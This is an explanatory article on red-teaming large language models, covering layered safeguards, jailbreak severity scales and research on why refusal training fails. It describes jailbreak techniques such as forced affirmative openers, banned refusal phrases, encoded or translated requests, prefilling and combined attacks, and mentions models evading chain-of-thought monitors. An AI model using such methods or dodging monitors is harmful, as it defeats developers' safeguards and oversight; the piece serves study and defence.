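# Red-teaming large language models: why jailbreaks still work through text, images and speech

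## What a jailbreak is and what it has to get past

A large language model is a program that writes text and, increasingly, takes in pictures and speech. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chat products that run on such models. Developers train the models and add filters so that they refuse certain requests, such as help with making a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past these safeguards and produces what they were meant to block. Red-teaming is an authorised attack on a system, meant to find its failures before hostile users do. For example, a bakery might pay someone to try to talk its ordering bot into promising a free wedding cake.

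### How a chat model writes, and how it learns to refuse

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. In a chat product, the sequence starts with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), followed by the user's message and then whatever the product has fetched, such as a web page or a file. Markers separate these parts, but the markers are tokens too, so the model has no separate channel for instructions and for the material it is meant to read.

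After its initial training on a large body of text, a model has no particular tendency to refuse anything until refusal training adds one. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes one way of doing this. At each turn of a conversation, a worker picked the more harmful of two possible replies. A second model, called the preference model, learned from these choices to give more harmful replies lower scores. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's parameters by trial and reward, to train the chat model to write replies that scored well.

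When someone uploads a picture to Claude, Anthropic's chat model, the product computes a hash (a short fingerprint of the image) and looks for it in databases of known child-abuse images, according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). The lookup returns a yes or a no, and an engineer can tell from the code that it will miss any image not in the databases. Refusal training, by contrast, changes a vast number of the model's parameters so that a refusal becomes the likely continuation of requests that resemble the ones in training. No line of code defines how close the resemblance must be, so people mostly find out by trying.

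Developers report refusals as rates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of a fixed set of hostile prompts about hacking, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. The gap probably overstates Astra's improvement a little, because attacker programs wrote the prompts specifically to break earlier OpenAI models. A higher refusal rate also isn't always better, since a model can be harmless by being useless. The model that Ganguli and colleagues found hardest to attack drafted sixteen replies and kept the two least harmful, and it tended to stay harmless by being evasive.

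### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and modalities

Michigan Public's *What happens when thousands of hackers try to break AI chatbots* (2023) describes how Ben Bowman, a contestant at that year's Def Con hacker convention in Las Vegas, tricked a chatbot into giving him a credit card number that it should have kept secret. This was a jailbreak because the user himself talked the model out of a restriction. It was a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks a single behaviour, whereas a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a whole domain.

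In a prompt injection, someone other than the user plants instructions in material that the model reads. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page about gardening, and the page's owner has hidden an instruction in it for any AI reader to recommend a certain brand of tea. If the summary recommends the tea, the injection has worked, and the user is its victim.

The term "prompt injection" is used in different ways, which causes some confusion. OpenAI calls the gardening case "indirect" prompt injection and reserves "direct" prompt injection for a user who tries to override the developer's instructions, a label that would fit Bowman's trick. Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, use the term for malicious instructions disguised as innocent input, whoever writes them. The narrower sense is more useful because it distinguishes a hostile user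 from a hostile web page.

A modality is a kind of input or output, such as text, images, speech or video. The question "What is the capital of Peru?" can reach a model as typed words, a photograph of a handwritten note or a recording of someone asking. A person would treat all three as the same question, but the model receives quite different data in each case, so a refusal it learned on typed text may not carry over to the photograph. OpenAI therefore tests separately with forbidden requests that combine text and images.

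### One request on its way through

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists three kinds of safeguard for a deployed product: refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and detection and disruption after the event. A request for help troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus is hard for any safeguard to judge, because a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker could type the same words. OpenAI restricts such help for ordinary accounts.

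A safety classifier is a separate model that reads inputs, outputs or internal signals and blocks what it classifies as harmful. The fast classifier that scans the conversation in this system only sorts by topic, and it passes messages about biology, chemistry or hacking to a slower, more careful monitor. It therefore flags a vaccine researcher as readily as an attacker, and it doesn't pass on requests about other kinds of harm, such as fraud. At this stage, Anthropic's classifiers can also add instructions to Claude's system prompt to steer the reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop Claude from replying.

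A jailbreak also has to get past the model itself, which can use the whole conversation, including hints of intent that build up over many messages, but little else. It cannot check, for example, whether the user really works at a hospital. OpenAI fills part of this gap from outside the conversation by switching Astra to a stricter refusal boundary for accounts it rates as higher risk, and by letting vetted laboratories apply for more help with dual-use work, which could serve good or bad ends.

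If Astra begins to answer, further checks run on the answer. In higher-risk uses, one classifier checks the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes for each token, for patterns that tend to precede harmful text. When it finds one, the system holds back the reply while a second check examines the content, then either resumes the reply or blocks it. These classifiers do not transfer between models, so OpenAI has to train new ones for each model. The slower monitor, a model trained to reason about safety policy, compares the reply with a catalogue of threats and blocks high-risk matches. This monitor can only judge text it can read, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* raises the possibility that a capable model and its user might converse in a language or code that a weaker monitor does not understand.

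OpenAI also monitors Astra's chain of thought, the working text that the model writes before it answers, but chiefly to catch the model doing things its user never asked for, such as deleting data. Someone who has jailbroken Astra into a harmful task did ask for it, so this monitor is not the obvious one to catch them. It also runs while the model works, so harm can occur before it intervenes, and it does not cover every interface customers use. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, and models of its class could evade such monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence for this comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to try.

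The last layer looks for misuse across conversations. When an account reaches a set risk threshold, OpenAI runs a deeper automated review, sometimes adds a human reviewer, and can then tighten the filters, restrict access, or suspend or ban the account. For some risky uses, Anthropic summarises each interaction and analyses the summaries together, which can expose an influence operation whose individual messages all look innocent. This may be the only layer that detects a user who asks forty harmless-looking questions over a month. But a ban does not undo the answers a user already has, and a careful user can spread the steps over several accounts and products, a tactic OpenAI includes in its threat model. Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, received 36,000 appeals and reversed 1,500 of the bans, according to its *Platform Security* (2025).

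Engineers call this arrangement a layered defence, because an attacker must defeat several imperfect safeguards. OpenAI trains Astra's biological refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two are less likely to share a weakness. In biology and chemistry, it also worries less about a single reply that gets past one layer, because it hypothesises that anyone building a weapon would need tailored help repeatedly.

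"Jailbreak" can therefore describe attacks of very different difficulty. The 91.5% above is for Astra with the production safeguards switched off, and someone who beats the bare model must still get past the classifiers and the account reviewers. Open-weight models are at the other extreme because anyone can download their parameters. Cheap techniques remove their refusals, users can disable any monitor that came with them, and the developer cannot patch the copies.

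### From war games to chatbots

Red-teaming is much older than language models. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, trace the colour to those simulations instead, and *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) dates the US military's formal use of "red team" to as early as the 1960s. In the 1980s the National Security Agency brought the method to computing by having teams attack classified systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" for much the same purpose.

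*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report on how criminals and states might abuse the technology, proposed red-team exercises for AI. It also raised the still unsettled question of whether these exercises could find most of the serious weaknesses or whether AI systems could be attacked in too many ways.

In an early attempt at large-scale red-teaming, Ganguli and colleagues (2022) paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States, most of them from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, to hold open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and make it "behave badly". The researchers left the workers to decide what counted as harm. The workers produced 38,961 attacks, though about 50 people were responsible for roughly 80% of them. They attacked four types of model in three sizes, up to 52 billion parameters, without knowing which type they were talking to. Models trained with reinforcement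 learning were harder to attack at larger sizes, but the other types were not. One safety measure was to show the model fourteen sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. This had looked effective in earlier tests with fixed questions, but it gave no significant protection over a plain model against live attackers. The most likely reason is that people, unlike a fixed list of questions, adjust when an approach fails.

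According to Gillespie and colleagues, OpenAI enlisted more than 50 experts, mainly from cybersecurity and from trust and safety (policing online platforms), to red-team GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. That August, red-teaming moved to a public event at Def Con. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), written for the White House science office, called it the first event of its kind.

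Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with the models, about nine messages each, according to the organisers' *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*. Participants could earn 20 points for getting a model to make false claims about a historical figure and 50 for getting it to show bias against a group, KQED reported. The organisers wanted people with different backgrounds and ways of talking from the engineers who test models inside the companies.

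### Who attacks, and how much they can see

Developers' own red teams see the most of how a model works. OpenAI's red-teamers had access to Astra's chain of thought and to the internal safeguard policies, so they could tell why an attempt had failed and adjust it. Developers want these teams to find weaknesses before launch, but Gillespie and colleagues point out that staff may not be able to refuse the work or raise concerns in public.

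Hired specialists get a partial view of a model's safeguards. Four private firms attacked Astra through a testing interface that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request, which ordinary customers can't see. The firms have a commercial interest in keeping their client, and the client defines what counts as a finding. Smaller developers that cannot afford their own team may hire such firms to do all their red-teaming.

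Government institutes want to know what malicious users could do with AI systems. The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, poses as an attacker and tries to extract answers that break a company's policies. It has found a jailbreak for every system it has tested. But it depends on the companies' cooperation, and it describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary.

Competition entrants see whatever the organisers show them, and they compete for points, prizes and reputation. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* describes a later Def Con contest that asked for flaws the model's documentation had missed and offered a grand prize for the best single submission. Bounty hunters work for money, on terms the developer sets. Anthropic offers substantial rewards to anyone who reports a universal jailbreak of its defences.

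Independent jailbreakers have access only to the ordinary product. Some are curious, some want an audience, and some want the forbidden answer. Without permission, their work is not red-teaming in the strict sense, even if they use the same techniques, and they risk losing their accounts. Developers still learn from them, and Anthropic pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of new jailbreaks.

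## Deciding what counts as a break

Before anyone attacks a model, the people running the exercise have to agree on what counts as a break. A bakery that hires someone to test its ordering bot must decide whether getting a free bread roll counts, or only a free wedding cake. It must also decide whether the tester plays a bored customer or a former employee who has read the bot's instructions, and whether he gets one try or a thousand. Whether the bot passes can depend on these choices.

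### Harms, attackers, access and budget

Teams usually start by choosing which harms to test for, but definitions of harm tend to differ between companies and products. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness*, a ranking of models that the company retired in January 2025, therefore kept to requests that nearly every developer would want a model to refuse. *ClearHarm*, a set of test questions from the research non-profit FAR.AI, is limited to unambiguous cases such as building chemical or nuclear weapons. FAR.AI made it after finding that many questions in older sets were allowed under at least one leading developer's rules. A model can follow its developer's rules by answering such a question and still be recorded as jailbroken. Harmful answers were also harder to get with the *ClearHarm* questions than with three older sets, so a team's choice of questions can make a model look stronger or weaker.

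Some results are out of scope. Anthropic doesn't try to stop people from extracting Claude's system prompts, because it publishes them. A company that keeps its discount rules in the system prompt would probably count the same extraction as a break.

The team also has to decide what kind of attacker to assume. Security engineers call a description of the attacker's aims, skills and resources a threat model. The choice affects the verdict because a beginner may learn a lot from an answer that teaches an expert nothing, but may be unable to use an answer containing mistakes that an expert would spot. The UK AI Security Institute warns that a model's compliance with harmful requests may not indicate risk, since it does not show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. The institute's own attackers are specialists, and it expects a novice to need far longer to develop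 a similar attack. However, a novice who finds a specialist's attack online can skip that work.

The type of access also matters when judging a break. Some customers can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples, and others use an interface that lacks some of the usual safeguards. Both kinds of access can introduce weaknesses that the ordinary chat product doesn't have. A break that relies on either is a real finding about that kind of access, but the developer may learn little from it about the chat product.

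How often a model breaks depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by a security start-up, gives the chance that a model breaks within one attempt. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, in November 2026, this was 5.7% for requests about chemical weapons. If attempts were independent and each had that chance, an attacker with fifteen attempts would succeed with probability 1 − 0.943¹⁵, or about 59%. Real attempts are not independent. Some requests are much better defended than others, which lowers the figure, while an attacker who learns from each failure raises it. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the tracker's tests showed that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

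A search that finds no break sets only a lower bound on the cost of finding one. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that in July 2026 FAR.AI tried combinations of publicly documented techniques on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found no universal jailbreak, and put the cost of finding one above $14,200. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got the same model to help with cyberattacks. Both reports can be true because an attacker can invent techniques that aren't publicly documented.

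Last, the team decides which results count as failures. It might count any answer that isn't a refusal, or only an answer that works. It might also count refusals of harmless requests against the model, as Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) does. Its index combines four public tests with a test of whether refusals hold under common attacks.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Most developers worry more about universal jailbreaks than narrow ones, but testers define "universal" in different ways. FAR.AI calls an attack universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or hacking. The UK AI Security Institute looks for an attack that works across a range of malicious requests and reliably extracts forbidden information about as accurate as a similarly capable model would give without safeguards.

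Suppose a developer forbids its model to give out cake recipes, and two testers each try 100 requests. The first tester gets 80 recipes that all leave out the oven temperature, and the second gets 70 excellent ones. The first attack fails the institute's standard because an unguarded model would have included the temperature, and it passes FAR.AI's only if the grader accepts a recipe without one. The second attack falls a few recipes short of FAR.AI's threshold, even though it is more useful to someone who wants to bake a cake.

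FAR.AI's rule is easier for outsiders to apply, since they can count successes. The institute's standard is closer to what an attacker cares about, but applying it requires a comparable model without safeguards and someone qualified to compare the answers. Meeting either standard doesn't show that an attack works on everything, since one that is universal for chemistry may fail on biology.

The argument for treating universal jailbreaks as worse than narrow ones depends on how much help an attacker needs. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, Davies (2025) describes them as a recipe for consistently getting harmful, accurate information to support a process that takes many interactions with the model. An attacker with twenty questions may have to find a new narrow jailbreak for each one, but would need to find a universal jailbreak only once.

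This argument is weaker where one answer is enough. A single unknown flaw in widely used software can let an attacker into thousands of systems, even if the jailbreak that revealed it worked only once. AI Frontiers similarly argues that limited jailbreaks in high-risk domains are still dangerous. In June 2026, an alleged narrow jailbreak led to the temporary suspension of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable public model. The distinction is therefore more useful for biological weapons, where an attacker probably needs help at many stages, than for hacking.

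### Requests that help both attackers and defenders

Dual-use requests create a different problem, because people disagree about whether the model should answer them. AI companies agree on the general danger, but sorting individual requests is much harder. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, reports that all six Forum members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have published safety frameworks that name advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

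Anthropic trains the classifiers around Fable 5 to sort cyber requests into four categories. In the table, an exploit is a program or method that takes advantage of a software flaw, and penetration testing means breaking into a client's systems, with their permission, to find weak points.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems; writing or debugging malicious software | Block |
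| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; writing exploits; finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging; installing patches; analysing logs; taking malicious software apart to study it | Allow, apart from mistakes |

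Anthropic says that defenders regularly use even some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading antivirus software or copying data out of a network. It prohibits them anyway because they have a high potential for harm and are common in real attacks. Because it judges each technique in general, its judgement will be wrong for some of the people who ask.

Whether work in the high-risk category is legitimate depends on who is doing it and with whose permission. A classifier can't distinguish a tester hired by a hospital from a thief who wants its patient records, so Anthropic blocks requests from both.

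The boundary between high-risk and low-risk vulnerability finding depends on what other companies' models can do. If only Fable 5 can find a certain kind of flaw, Anthropic wants to block the search, but if many widely available models can find it, Anthropic would rather let Fable 5 find and fix it. The boundary can therefore move when a competitor releases a better model. The classifier also has to decide during the search, before anyone knows how hard the flaw is to find.

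Repairing code is benign when the flaw is simple or already known. But a model asked to repair a program has to look for its flaws, and may find a serious one. The jailbreak behind the June suspension was close to the line between benign repair and finding serious flaws. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in a security newsletter, reports that Anthropic regarded it as a borderline case of routine defensive work, while the US government feared the model could help attackers.

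A tester has to know these categories before recording a result. Anthropic deliberately blocks some low-risk requests, so a tester can defeat a safeguard and obtain something that the company does not consider very worrying and that may not help an attacker at all.

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes ignoring users' stated intentions and judging the technical content of a request on five dimensions: how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how much harm could follow, how technically complex the request is, how much the answer would help defenders, and how often legitimate users need it. This would probably make decisions more consistent, and it removes the incentive to lie about one's job. However, it can't distinguish the hospital's tester from the thief, because their requests have the same content.

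### Why people disagree about how easy jailbreaking is

The UK AI Security Institute measures safeguards by how long its experts need to find a strong universal jailbreak. In one example from Davies, a model took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different companies at the time, some took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours.

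Davies attributes the difference between domains to money and effort. Companies have built extra classifiers and training for a fairly narrow set of biological requests, and these don't protect against requests about other subjects. The institute adds that a category with few benign uses may be easier to defend without making the product worse for other users, which would help explain why hacking is a difficult case. Safeguards can have gaps even within one category, and the institute's testers have seen models answer some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

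Differences in robustness between companies also seem to depend more on effort than on how intelligent their models are. The institute compared models' robustness in a public attack competition with their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The scores explained about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies contrasts this with two models released six months apart. The first took ten minutes to break for biological misuse, and the second took more than seven hours. He credits this roughly fortyfold increase to targeted investment.

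Expert time is a rough measure, as Davies says. The ten-minute break in that last comparison used an attack that was already public, while the team had to invent one for the seven-hour break. A team that knew different attacks might have recorded quite different times. The figures are also from 2025, though FAR.AI again found a large gap between companies in July 2026.

Open-weight models are vulnerable because users can remove their safeguards. In the institute's tests, attacks on them took far less time than attacks on well-defended closed models, but about as long as attacks on poorly defended closed models. One possible remedy is to leave certain harmful material out of the training data, so that there is less dangerous knowledge to unlock. The institute describes the evidence for this as early, and it is unclear how precisely developers can remove harmful abilities while keeping useful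 ones.

Gray Swan's tests from late 2026 show a similar weakness to prompt injection. iAfrica reports that Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL failed within fifteen attacks 94.3% of the time, compared with 2.3% for Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon. These are the extremes, so the typical gap between open and closed models is presumably smaller.

This helps explain why system cards, academic papers and social media give different impressions. A system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a model, may describe long and mostly unsuccessful attacks on biological safeguards. Soon after the release, someone posts a screenshot of the same model producing a stream of abuse. Both accounts can be accurate, because the company focused on biology and the user picked an easier target. A paper might add a result from an open-weight model, or from questions that some developers allow their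 models to answer. None of these results can be assumed to hold for another category of harm, company or kind of access without a new test.

### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

Once a tester has found a break, the developer has to decide how much it matters. In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores to get its level.

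Capability gain is how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The maximum score of 4 is for expert-level output, or output that speeds experts up significantly, with severe consequences if misused. The score is lower if only some of the answers work and the attacker needs an expert to tell which. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0.

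The second axis is breadth, the number of different tasks, targets or types of attack for which the technique works. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores zero. Breadth is a graded version of the distinction between narrow and universal jailbreaks.

Ease of weaponisation is the effort needed to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack. It concerns skill at using language models, whereas capability gain concerns skill at hacking. A jailbreak could help expert hackers a great deal and still take a very patient prompter to operate.

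Discoverability, the remaining axis, measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the highest score, while one that takes months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential gets zero. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore raise its severity even though the technique hasn't changed.

Reviewers may raise the resulting level but never lower it. They might raise it if a narrow or unreliable technique has exposed a new critical flaw in widely deployed software, if the developer cannot fix the problem quickly, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another.

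Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a common piece of Java software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw at that time, when Anthropic assumes no other tool or model could, the jailbreak would have given an attacker something new and received a higher severity level. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

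This is a sensible way to decide which jailbreak to fix first, because an attacker gains little from tricking a model into doing what a free tool already does, but it doesn't show whether the safeguards work. A company's jailbreaks could be rated less severe only because a competitor released a model with fewer restrictions. The safeguards would still fail, and the same technique might produce something much more harmful from the company's next model.

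### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework that closely resembles Anthropic's draft. Both cover only cyber jailbreaks and measure them against a moving baseline. Anthropic belongs to the Forum, but Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* found no confirmation that the company had helped write the new version.

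The four axes now have slightly different names: capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. The Forum scores each from 0 to 3, grouping the first two as severity and the last two as likelihood, then adds the scores to get a rating from low to critical. It uses capability gain to set both a minimum and a maximum for the other scores. A technique that is public and easy to use should not get a high rating if it only gives attackers something they could have gotten elsewhere.

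Tom's Hardware gives the example of flooding a website with traffic until it stops working. Criminals already sell this as a service, so a jailbroken model that does it no better has a capability gain of zero. The score rises if the model can produce a more effective attack than the ones on sale. The Forum says a jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful, but developers should deal with it through their usual policies and ordinary security ratings.

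The criterion for the top capability-gain score has changed in substance. Anthropic's draft requires the model to give help at the level of a human expert, or help that speeds experts up. Under the Forum's version, a jailbreak gets the top score of 3 when the model performs attacks about as well as it would without safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's test for a universal jailbreak is similar, but it also requires the technique to work across a range of requests.

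The Forum scores scope separately, and its top score of 3 is fairly easy to reach. A jailbreak gets a 3 if it works, without redesign, in at least two unrelated categories of cyber work, such as finding flaws and writing malicious software, even if it fails in every other category. FAR.AI, by contrast, calls a jailbreak universal only if it works on more than three quarters of the requests.

For ease of deployment, a zero means a skilled person must steer the model throughout, and a 3 means a novice can start an automated task with little effort. For discovery, a zero means finding the technique requires heavy spending on computing, privileged access or specialised equipment, and a 3 means anyone can look it up. The Forum invited comments until 21 December 2026 and advised people not to rely on the ratings in the meantime.

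### Objections to severity scores

Resilient Cyber compares these proposals with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has scored software flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades. CVSS gave companies and governments a shared way to rate flaws. Many organisations also used the scores to decide what to repair first, which worked badly because the basic score does not show whether attackers are using a flaw or whether anyone can reach the affected machine. Resilient Cyber cites research which found that choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced repair rules based on CVSS with a method that considers more of the circumstances.

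Jailbreak scores have a similar gap. The same technique might work on a shop's customer-service bot and on an AI agent that can change a company's live systems, where it would be more dangerous. According to Business Standard, Microsoft would judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, rather than by the technique alone. A developer scoring a jailbreak can't know every place where customers have installed the model, so the customers would have to finish the assessment. Resilient Cyber expects that most won't, because most didn't do so for CVSS scores.

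Another objection is about who maintains the scale. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* complains that Anthropic is trying to write rules for its whole industry. Moving the work to the Forum would involve several companies, but their own products would still be the ones scored. Those companies also know the most about how their safeguards fail, so excluding them would not help much either. Resilient Cyber would prefer an existing standards group, ideally OWASP, a security organisation that is developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The article's writer discloses being a founding member of that project.

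If several scoring systems remain in use, they may rank the same jailbreak differently. 0din's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a rival score that rises with the number of models and vendors a technique affects. Suppose a technique works on ten models, but an eleventh model without safeguards already does the same task as well as any of them. 0din would score the technique higher because it works on ten models, while Anthropic and the Forum would give it a capability gain of zero.

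## Why trained refusals leave gaps

Refusal training leaves weaknesses that have persisted through several generations of models, and researchers can explain many of them fairly well. These explanations help testers guess where to look for the next jailbreak, and help developers see whether a repair has removed the cause of a weakness or only blocked one way of exploiting it.

### Goals that conflict

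*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) was the first paper to set out two explanations that later papers still use. One, called competing objectives, is that the goals a chat model is trained on can conflict. The model learns to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals usually agree, but an attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would mean disobeying an instruction or writing a very unlikely sentence.

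Suppose a bakery's bot must not reveal the sourdough recipe. A customer asks it to start its reply with an enthusiastic yes and then explain how to make the bread. The opening line is harmless, and training penalises the bot for refusing harmless instructions, so it writes the line. A refusal would now be an odd continuation, because people who have just agreed rarely refuse in the next sentence.

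Wei and colleagues tried this kind of attack on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 32 requests from the two companies' own red-teaming, such as which tools one needs to cut down a stop sign. GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests when asked plainly, 22% when told to open with enthusiastic agreement, and 6% when told to open with "Hello!" instead. Another attack banned the phrases that refusals normally contain, and GPT-4 answered 25%. When the researchers reversed those rules to encourage apologies, it answered none. These comparisons suggest that the content of the instructions mattered, not just the strangeness of the prompt. However, the counts are small (22% is seven requests and 6% is two), and the researchers counted any on-topic reply as an answer, whether or not it was accurate.

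Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack on it failed, including one that worked on 75% of the requests with GPT-4. But Claude also refused a harmless request when the researchers put it in the same role play. And for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the other attacks still worked on Claude.

Wei and colleagues argue that a larger model would not remove this conflict, because the conflict comes from how developers train chat models. Reinforcement learning rewards good replies but also penalises the model for moving too far from the text predictor it started as, so the model always gives up some safety to produce plausible text. Wei and colleagues suggest that a full solution might have to bring human values into the initial training.

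### Requests unlike the ones in training

The other explanation is mismatched generalisation. A model's initial training covers far more kinds of text than its refusal training, so the model may understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse. If the bakery's bot learned to refuse requests for the recipe in English, it may still reveal the recipe to someone who asks in a simple cipher it can read.

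Wei and colleagues tested this with a standard encoding for sending files as plain characters. GPT-4 answered 34% of the encoded requests and Claude v1.3 answered 38%. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3%, mostly because it couldn't make sense of them. The more capable models could read the encoding, but their refusals didn't cover it.

*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 attacks on nine models and found something similar with languages. Translating forbidden questions into Zulu worked for 76% of them on GPT-4 but only 14% on Llama 3, a small open-weight model from Meta. Llama 3 isn't necessarily safer, since it may just be worse at Zulu.

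Developers can add the missing kind of request to the refusal training, but this repair can be narrow. In tests by Chu and colleagues, Llama 3 answered 39% of the questions when asked them plainly, but at most 2% when they came wrapped in any of three famous jailbreak prompts from the internet. The model had probably learned to recognise the prompts rather than the harm in the questions. An automated attack that starts from a known jailbreak and improves it by random search still worked on 88% of the questions.

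Attackers can also combine techniques. The strongest combination in Wei and colleagues' tests worked on 94% of the 32 requests with GPT-4, and on 93% of another 317 that the researchers had not seen when they designed it. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that combined techniques can succeed against a model that resists each one alone. Training against every combination would be a lot of work, because twenty techniques make 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three.

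Both explanations are still hypotheses. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the parameters or training data of GPT-4 and Claude, so their evidence is indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two explanations together a prominent hypothesis and says that researchers don't yet understand well enough why particular attacks succeed.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

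The customer's line of delighted agreement may work for a more specific reason. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that refusal training mainly changes how a reply begins. Let *x* be a request and *h* a harmful answer made up of the tokens *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on. The probability that the model writes the whole answer is

P(*h* | *x*) = P(*h*₁ | *x*) × P(*h*₂, *h*₃, … | *x*, *h*₁)

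Training can make this product tiny by shrinking only the first factor, the probability of the first harmful token. The second factor may stay close to 1, in which case anyone who can get the first token into the reply will probably get the rest.

Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older open-weight model from Meta, began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then took the version of the model from before safety training, started its replies with the first words of an apology and let it continue. This achieved most of the effect of safety training, cutting the rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%.

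In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first tokens of the harmful answer and the model continues from there. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 42% of the time with five prefilled tokens and 57% of the time with forty. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do this, and in 2024 Anthropic's API also let customers write the start of Claude's reply.

Ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn more than how to refuse at the start of a reply. The people who write example replies don't begin a harmful answer and then refuse to finish it. During reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never reaches the middle of a harmful answer, so training never penalises what it would have written there.

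Qi and colleagues supplied the missing examples by training the model on 256 harmful requests. Half the time, the reply began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched abruptly to a refusal. After this training, prefilling attacks succeeded only 3% to 5% of the time. The model's replies became slightly less useful, beating a reference model's 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. Attacks that use software to search for a string of characters that triggers compliance still succeeded on 18% to 19% of requests, down from 37% to 66%.

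Shallow refusals also help explain why fine-tuning removes them so easily. Qi and colleagues trained the original model on 100 harmful examples, and six small updates raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. The updates changed the opening tokens most. When the researchers limited how far training could move the first five tokens, the same kind of attack raised the rate to only 4.6%. A company that fine-tunes models for customers could impose this limit, but someone who has downloaded a model can leave it out.

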